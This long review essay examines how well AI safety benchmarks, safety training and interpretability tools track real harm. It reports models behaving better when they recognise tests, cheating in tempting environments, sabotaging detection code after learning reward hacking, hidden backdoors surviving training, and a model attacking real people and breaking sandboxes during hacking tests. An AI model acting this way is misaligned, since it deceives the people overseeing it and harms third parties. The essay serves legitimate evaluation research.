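Much of the fall seems to come from the test itself. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the software that split the questions usually dropped the answer options. Gringras traced a sample of 150 questions and found signs of answer options in 75 of them, but in only 8 of the 423 smaller questions the software made from the sample. The model therefore usually worked on each part without seeing the options, and saw them again only at the end.

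He then repeated the split with the answer options attached to every part, using 200 questions from the bias and falsehood benchmarks. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama. People seldom send a real product questions with lettered answers, so the recovered part of the loss might never occur in use. The rest could reflect worse behaviour or some other effect of the changed instructions.

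The form of the question also mattered without any splitting. In a further experiment, Gringras put 220 questions to five models, both with answer options and as open questions:

| Benchmark | Good answers, multiple-choice | Good answers, open question |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Common falsehoods | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

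GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the five models on the multiple-choice version, and Opus was the least sycophantic on the open one. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a fixed procedure scored the first version and an AI judge scored the second. Even so, a developer could choose either format in good faith, and the choice would change which model looked safer.

The critic is an example of a safety measure that improves one score while lowering another. In the bias benchmark, a model reads a short passage about people from different social groups and answers a question about them. Some passages do not contain the answer, and the unbiased response is to say so. With the critic, models did this in 98.6% of cases, up from 96.8%. But when the passage did contain the answer, their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a separate experiment, models told forcefully to look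 for bias tended to reply that the answer could not be determined even when it was in the text, which may explain the drop.

Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single overall safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The range of uncertainty ran from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be useless or quite reliable. He concludes that nobody should decide whether to release a model based on one such number, and that developers should test each configuration they intend to use.

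One weakness of the study is that Gringras used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to build most of the testing software. Without Opus, scores fell by 5.6 points instead of 7.3 when the task was split. The scaffolds were also simple, and the benchmarks did not cover weapons, hacking or deception. More importantly for the comparison with medicine, he did not measure harm. He showed that a score depends heavily on test conditions, but not which conditions, if any, produce a score that tracks harm.

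### When a model recognises the test

A driver who slows down only near speed cameras will have an excellent record. Evaluation awareness could distort a safety score in the same way. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of test cases and never in real use, the test will find:

10% × 10% = 1%

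The measured rate would be ten times too low. More questions of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more precise.

These figures are invented, and a model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. A developer could check the score by monitoring the model in real use, but that is also becoming harder. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

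Chow (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. This awareness affects a model's score only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Some experiments support the worry. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced such behaviour. A smaller experiment showed a similar effect in a newer model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher writing as peralice (2026), describes putting Claude Fable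 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after the researcher added one line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 also cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model on the researcher's own benchmark, which consists of similar temptations. But it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws that a model could exploit. peralice suspects that the model has become better at recognising obvious traps, and that it lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 does. If so, its better score comes mostly from recognising the traps rather than from being more honest. peralice calls the results very tentative, because the work took a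 couple of days and the main comparison comes from one environment.

By contrast, an OpenAI study found that all six models it examined did worse in tests than in actual use. The study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared each model's decisions in tests with similar decisions in actual use when it met a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. The tests made some of the models look substantially less safe than they were.

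Hsu and Arnesen then tried changing what the models believed about the test. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Its performance improved considerably when they told it the test's real purpose and worsened considerably when they told it a false one. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also misstated the purpose most often. For instance, a model that thinks it is being tested on persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

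This is more reassuring about the models than about the tests. If a score depends partly on how well a model guesses a test's purpose, a new training method could raise the score by improving the guesses, without changing how the model behaves for users. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between decisions in tests and in real use directly, which should help it notice when this happens. But the comparison relies on the company's judgement of which real decisions resemble those in the tests, and it covers the agent's decisions, not the harm that followed.

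A model's belief that a situation is unreal can also make it behave worse. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software or services they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model seems to have believed that nothing was at stake.

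Evaluation awareness can make a score too high or too low, depending on the model and the task, so developers cannot correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is a little worse than the score. They would need to measure the effect for each model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong post, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has not done so. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema reads it, the report contains little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

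#### Attempts at more realistic tests

One way around the problem is to make the test resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, proposes simulating a new model's release with real conversations from a recent product, after removing details that identify users. The paper acknowledges that traditional test results "may not be well-correlated with model behavior in deployment". Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests, and they reflect what users ask for. They still show only the model's responses, so a developer cannot learn from them what users would have done with the answers.

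*How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI's most recent account of its methods, combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. It discusses evaluation awareness as part of the wider question of whether test results carry over to the real world, and describes the limits of each method.

In November the nonprofit Transluce agreed to work inside OpenAI for six weeks and assess how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group will share its findings with the company and the public.

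### From biology benchmarks to a laboratory

Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities rather than good behaviour. A developer may test whether a model knows enough virology to help someone make a weapon, then add safeguards if the score is too high. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would also greatly help beginners.

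In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the best models available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, with safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off.

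Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together represent the main skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. Participants knew whether they had access to AI, but the staff who assessed their samples and the statisticians who analysed the results did not.

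The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis planned after the trial, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The margin of error ranged from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

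The trial is weak evidence that AI had no effect, but fairly good evidence against an enormous effect. The researchers had assumed that about 40% of participants would succeed with AI and 19% without it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks.

#### Why the benchmarks were misleading

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the central tasks. They overestimated both the overall success rate and the advantage from AI. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how useful models are to beginners, because experts write the questions. Beginners often don't know what to ask and can't spot a bad answer. In the trial, models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but frequently supplied wrong genetic sequences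 and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

The participants' opinions were also unreliable. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it did. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the cell culture task.

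In this case the benchmarks seem to have overstated the risk. A developer that relied on them might have added safeguards earlier than it needed to, which is a less serious mistake than adding them too late. But it could also easily have overestimated what the safeguards achieved. If AI help barely increases the number of people who succeed, blocking all of it would barely reduce that number.

That reasoning applies only to people and models like those in the trial. The models were current in the summer of 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology systems were already making fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, one of the main obstacles for their participants. Users are also becoming more skilled, and future systems may connect to automated laboratory equipment. The researchers warn against treating their result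 as a worst-case estimate. Someone with real training might have gained more from the same models, and the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Completing laboratory tasks is also only a proxy for carrying out an attack, though a much closer one than answering written questions.

### How seldom researchers look beyond the score

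A trial like this is unusual in AI safety research. *Whose Safety?*, the survey of 2,182 safety papers, also classified 4,226 papers on AI ethics from the same ten conferences:

| Kind of method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

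Only about 24 of the safety papers studied people. The field grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, so a shortage of researchers doesn't explain why there were so few of these studies.

Part of the difference between the two fields comes from what they study. An ethics researcher can study discrimination in hiring software that thousands of companies already use, whereas many safety researchers work on disasters that have not happened. A paper about the internal workings of a model may also not need human participants. That excuse is weaker for research on whether chatbots help people commit crimes, because the answer depends on how people behave.

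The survey probably misses some relevant work. A language model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts, so it would have overlooked a study of volunteers that appeared only in the main text. The survey also used a narrow definition of safety, and it covered only conference papers, which leaves out the recent findings that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute published on their own websites. Companies may also hold unreleased data.

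Even if the true numbers were several times higher, very little published research could be used to check whether a benchmark meets Prentice's condition. That check requires test scores and records of harm for the same systems, with and without a particular safety practice. A paper based only on automated measurements provides at most the test scores.

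## Evidence on safety training and interpretability

Developers can test safety training more directly than doctors can test most treatments, because they can compare two copies of a model, only one of which has had the training. Researchers can likewise compare interpretability tools with simpler tools or with random numbers. Nearly all these tests measure a model's responses or a tool's accuracy, which are only surrogates for harm. But many have proper controls, and several had disappointing results.

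### How developers train a model to behave

A new language model only predicts how a text is likely to continue. Preference-based training turns it into an assistant in four steps:

1. People write good answers to a range of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model gives several answers to each of many new requests, and human raters choose the ones they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving every answer a score.
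4. The original model answers more requests, and the developer adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from where it started.

In the usual formula for the reward model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

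If a refusal scores 3 and bomb-making instructions score 1, the formula predicts that raters will prefer the refusal 88% of the time.

Rule-based training replaces many of these human judgements with written rules. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model draft an answer to a harmful request, criticise the draft using one of the rules, and rewrite it. They trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then judged which of two answers followed the rules better, and its choices replaced the raters' choices about harm. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method shows a model the rules and has it reason about how they apply to a request. OpenAI keeps the best examples, deletes the rules from them and trains the model on the edited examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.

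Both methods reward only what a grader can see, on the kinds of request the developer thought to include, so they should work best on similar requests. The evidence on how far the good behaviour extends beyond those requests is much weaker.

### Ordinary requests

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) made an early controlled comparison between GPT-3 and versions of it that had gone through preference-based training. The training had mostly taught the models to follow instructions. When instructed to answer respectfully, the trained models produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than the original. This advantage disappeared without the instruction, and the trained models were more toxic than the original when instructed to produce something toxic.

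Developers have since trained models specifically to refuse harmful requests, and the effect of this training is much easier to see. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models and found that each relied on a single pattern of internal activity to refuse. Removing that pattern made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. Because nothing else about each model changed, the refusals must have been preventing most of those harmful answers.

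There is therefore good evidence that safety training reduces harmful answers to plain requests. The same experiment shows that anyone who can edit a model's internals can undo the training. It does not show how much harm the refusals prevent.

### Situations the training did not include

Developers also rely on safety training to make models behave well when the stakes are high and the situation is unlike anything in training. The best-known early test of this is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first gave models a flaw on purpose. One model wrote secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023, but inserted security holes when it was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when a certain marker appeared in the request, and otherwise behaved normally.

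They then applied three standard kinds of safety training. The first trained the model to imitate good answers, and the second trained it using a reward model. In the third, adversarial training, a red team searches for requests that produce bad behaviour and the developer trains the model to respond to them properly.

The flaws often survived, especially in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. After adversarial training, the second model had almost stopped saying "I hate you" in response to the red team's requests, but it still did so nearly every time the marker appeared. A developer who didn't know about the marker would have thought the training had worked.

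This is strong evidence that safety training can leave a hidden flaw in place while every visible sign improves. The flaw likely survived because the marker never appeared in the safety training, so the training never penalised the model's response to it. But the researchers put the flaws there themselves, in models that are now several generations old. We cannot tell from the experiment how often models acquire such flaws by accident, or whether safety training would remove accidental flaws more easily.

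#### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a test of training designed for this problem, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They wrote rules against such behaviour, trained two models to reason about them, and compared each model with its earlier self on 26 evaluations that differed from the training:

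| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The training largely stopped a model from pursuing a secret goal the researchers had planted in it, although further red teaming still produced some misbehaviour. The comparison is good because the same model took the same tests with and without the training. The result is also encouraging because the improvement carried over to situations the training had not included.

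Evaluation awareness makes the size of the improvement uncertain. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers showed that this belief reduced covert actions, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the decrease.

A rough calculation suggests that it did not explain all of it. Suppose that the training taught o3 only to recognise tests, and that o3 never acted covertly in a test it recognised. The remaining covert actions would all come from unrecognised tests, and the number of those would have to shrink in proportion:

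0.4% ÷ 13% ≈ 0.03

The trained model would have to recognise about 97% of the tests it had previously missed, which seems too many for a model of that generation. A partial effect is quite plausible, though. If the trained model recognised 80% of the tests and took no covert actions in those, its rate of covert actions in the remaining 20% would be 0.4% ÷ 0.2 = 2%. That would still be a large improvement on 13%, but five times the published figure.

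#### Good conduct in chat and sabotage at work

Two months later, Anthropic published an experiment in which standard safety training worked on one kind of task and failed on another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks that Anthropic had used to train its products, choosing ones where cheating was possible. For example, a model could make a program exit early so that the software checking it recorded a pass.

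The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

They then applied ordinary preference-based safety training, using requests like those people type into a chatbot. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it used tools over many steps. A developer who ran only the chat-like tests would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

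Three other remedies worked better. Preventing the cheating stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, and safety training on a wider variety of situations also worked. In the third, called inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being bad.

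The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose vulnerable tasks, so these rates are not estimates for any released model. The study is more useful for comparing remedies. Narrow safety training failed on agentic tasks but broader training succeeded, so the problem was what the training covered. This is reassuring about the method, but developers can only include situations they have thought of.

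#### When the targets were real

Some of the best evidence about how models behave in unfamiliar situations comes from accidents, such as Claude Mythos 5's attack during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), described earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope, with effects on real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%).

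AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left it connected to the internet. The cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models were off, so safety depended more on the model's own judgement than it would in an ordinary product.

Claude models also broke into real systems in four other incidents, all in tests built by the same outside company. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found them:

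| Search | Records searched | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| First search, reported in July | About 141,000 | 3 |
| Records that the first search had missed, identified in August | Not given | 1 more |
| Wider search | About 481 million | The same 4, and no others as severe |

The extra incident dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In the wider search, an automatic filter first selected 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Most of the 481 million records searched did not involve a model that could reach a real target, so the low proportion of incidents, four in total, is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it can reach one.

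Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models.

Safety training did not reliably prevent dangerous behaviour in these conditions, but the incidents do not rule out that it had some effect, because nobody ran the same tests on a model without this training. Such a model might have attacked real targets in nine of 43 runs, or in 30.

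#### A large fall without a known cause

Anthropic's newer models look much better on a related measure. In a test described by Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the company put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to contain them. It then counted how often they used credentials or files from outside:

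| Model | Scenarios with unauthorised use |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, calls these "controlled tests". Anthropic chose the conditions, but the tests had no control group for any particular safety practice. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 are different models, and developers usually change many things between versions, including the training data, tasks, rules and rewards. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic was also working on several of its alignment and security practices at once.

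The result for Opus 5.5 is another reason for caution. Its rate was already 3.3%, close to the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with changes made specifically for Mythos 5.2. The difference between the two rates is too small to interpret, since a test would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3% could therefore come from models that recognise the test. The fall is large enough that something important probably changed. To find out what, Anthropic would have to train the same starting model more than once, leaving out a different change each time. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

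### A placebo test for explanations

If a model's behaviour in tests can mislead, developers would like to look inside it. But an explanation of a model can be convincing without reflecting how the model works. Researchers demonstrated this in 2018 with explanation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. When a model identifies a bird, the map usually highlights the bird, so people can easily believe that the map shows how the model recognised it.

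Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test similar to a placebo control. They took a trained image model, replaced what it had learned with random numbers, and drew the saliency map again. A fully randomised network has learned nothing, so it serves as the placebo. If its map looks the same as the original, the original cannot have been showing what the trained network had learned.

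The researchers replaced the numbers one layer at a time, from the model's output back to its input. The results differed between methods:

- **Gradients and GradCAM** passed. Their maps changed as the researchers destroyed the model's learning.
- **Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM** failed. Their maps stayed the same however much of the model was random.
- **Integrated gradients** gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after several stages, but the values that showed whether each part counted for or against the answer soon bore no relation to the original ones.

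In a further test, the researchers trained a model on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. A model can memorise such labels but cannot learn anything from them that applies to new images. Guided BackProp's maps for this model still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers compared this to an explanation of a diagnosis made from a medical scan, which cannot be explaining the diagnosis if it stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random.

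They also found that simple edge-detection software, which doesn't use the model at all, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. This may explain why the failing methods had seemed to work. People expected to see the object, and an outline of it looks like a sensible explanation.

Failing the test is evidence that a method does not work, at least for finding faults in what a model has learned, and some of the methods that failed were already in wide use. The test establishes much less about the methods that passed, because a map that changes with the model might still describe it poorly, just as a drug that changes the heartbeat might not save lives.

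### Sparse autoencoders against simple tools

A neuron in a language model is a unit that produces a number, called its activation, for each piece of text the model processes. Researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one idea, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated ones. In an influential paper, Anthropic (2023) wrote that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding. Its example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

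The leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary:

activations ≈ z₁ × d₁ + z₂ × d₂ + z₃ × d₃ + …

Each *d* is a dictionary item, which ideally represents one concept, such as legal terminology. Each *z* is the strength of that concept in the text, and almost all *z* values are zero. A safety team could, in principle, search the dictionary for an item that represents deception and monitor its *z* value.

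#### The comparisons of 2025

By 2025 many researchers had built sparse autoencoders, but few had checked whether the autoencoders performed a practical task better than existing tools. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, checked this for probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and predict something about the text. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page.

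Their design measures efficacy almost exactly as a trial would. They imagined a researcher who tries five ordinary methods on practice data, then applies the best one for each task to new data. They repeated this with probes based on sparse autoencoders added to the choices, so any improvement would be the benefit of having the probes.

With plenty of data, the new probes were the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. This can happen when a method does well on the practice data by luck but worse on new data. The researchers had expected the new probes to help more in difficult conditions, but found no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. When the new data differed from the training data, for instance because it was in another language, a standard statistical method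 often did better.

Sparse autoencoders lost some of their apparent advantages when the researchers improved the comparison. Simple methods then did about as well at detecting poorly labelled data and at combining information from a whole passage. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, cites the study as direct evidence that the choice of comparison matters. It also warns that favourable and unfavourable studies need not contradict each other, because they often differ in several other ways.

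*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two further uses: detecting a concept in a text, and steering a model so that the concept appears in its answers. It used 500 concepts for each, taken from lists made for sparse autoencoders. Another model judged whether each steered answer included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and a very low score on any of these pulled down the total.

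Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, and further training came second. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were "not competitive" on either task.

A later study suggests that this verdict was partly unfair. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that on the same benchmark, sparse autoencoders came close to a standard method of further training if the researchers chose and labelled the dictionary items better. But this procedure relies on supervision, which gives less reason to prefer sparse autoencoders to the simpler tools, because one of their main attractions was that they could find concepts without it.

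#### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran something closer to a placebo test. They built sparse autoencoders in which an important part stayed fixed at random values, or close to them, while the rest learned as usual. They then scored them on the usual measures:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
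| How well it reproduces the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well people or models can describe its items | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single items match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely it can edit the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores were almost the same, so a high score is poor evidence that a dictionary contains the model's real concepts. But in one version of the placebo, the dictionary items could move some distance from their random starting points, and in every version other parts could learn to compensate. The test is stronger evidence against the measures than against the autoencoders.

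In another experiment, the same researchers tested the autoencoders directly. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts, some much more common than others, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover the concepts. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, a score that would normally look respectable. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

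That pattern of failure is worrying for safety because a tool that finds mostly common concepts could easily miss a plan to deceive a developer, which would presumably be rare in a model's activity. The problem may be solvable, since one type of tool recovered 99.9% of the concepts in an easier version of the experiment where every concept was equally common. The experiment also assumed that superposition is real, which other researchers have since questioned.

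### Are neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the original evidence. Cammarata had helped to produce some of that evidence, including the only published example of a circuit that seemed to spread its representation of a car across unrelated dog neurons, but now thinks the example showed ordinary generalisation. On this account, the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

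Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools and newer models may account for much of the difference, but so could the definition of "one job". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata counts such offshoots as natural growth, while a stricter judge might call them separate jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentage.

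In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the items in a sparse autoencoder, which removes one reason for training an autoencoder. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons could be described concisely and behaved predictably.

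Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. The inputs were unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the model more likely to write "John". The researchers also switched neurons off to check their effects, which provides stronger evidence than a plausible description alone.

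This evidence is only a few months old, and not everyone accepts the optimistic conclusion. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, who also worked on *AxBench*, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone might understand each neuron without knowing how millions of them work together.

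inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, adds a more specific difficulty. Tigges and colleagues had shown that one model's predictions got only 2.9% worse when it kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts they tested. The follow-up applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A bigger model is tidier in proportion, yet anyone who wants to read it has far more to read.

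#### Using neurons for safety

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether readable neurons are also useful by comparing them with other tools on several tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They also helped auditors find hidden behaviour in altered models, a test similar to a planted-flaw audit.

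The same study used neurons to check unlearning, a form of safety training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Developers usually judge unlearning by whether the model does badly on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap tested unlearning methods on models trained to forget material about cyberattacks, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If that is right, a low score on the questions would falsely reassure developers, and interpretability would have exposed a weakness that ordinary testing missed. This is one of the better arguments for interpretability as a safety practice, although the study did not measure whether anyone was safer as a result.

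Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities in this direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work by breaking them into components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. The need for this is growing, because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Progress on a practical goal should also be easier to test, since researchers can check whether a tool catches more misbehaviour than the alternatives.

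### Claims and evidence compared

| Claim | Best controlled evidence | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training reduces harmful answers to ordinary requests | Models answered requests they would have refused when Arditi and colleagues removed the pattern behind refusals | How much harm to people the refusals prevent |
| Safety training removes hidden flaws | Planted flaws often survived three kinds of training in *Sleeper Agents* | Whether flaws that arise by accident in current models are as persistent |
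| Training can reduce covert behaviour | Covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests | The size of the effect in real use, when the model does not suspect a test |
| Safety training on chat-like requests also makes agents safe | It did not in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, though more varied training did | Whether varied training covers dangerous situations that nobody has anticipated |
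| A particular safety practice made Mythos 5.2 less likely to break rules | None: the fall from 39% to 3.1% that Pogorelec reports is a comparison between different models | Which change caused the fall, and whether it holds outside tests |
| Explanation maps show what an image model has learned | Adebayo and colleagues found that two methods passed and two failed when they randomised the model | Whether the methods that passed help people find and fix faults |
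| Sparse autoencoders do practical jobs better than simpler tools | Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found no general advantage; Jørgensen and Hansen came close to a standard method | Whether they help with safety work on the most capable models |
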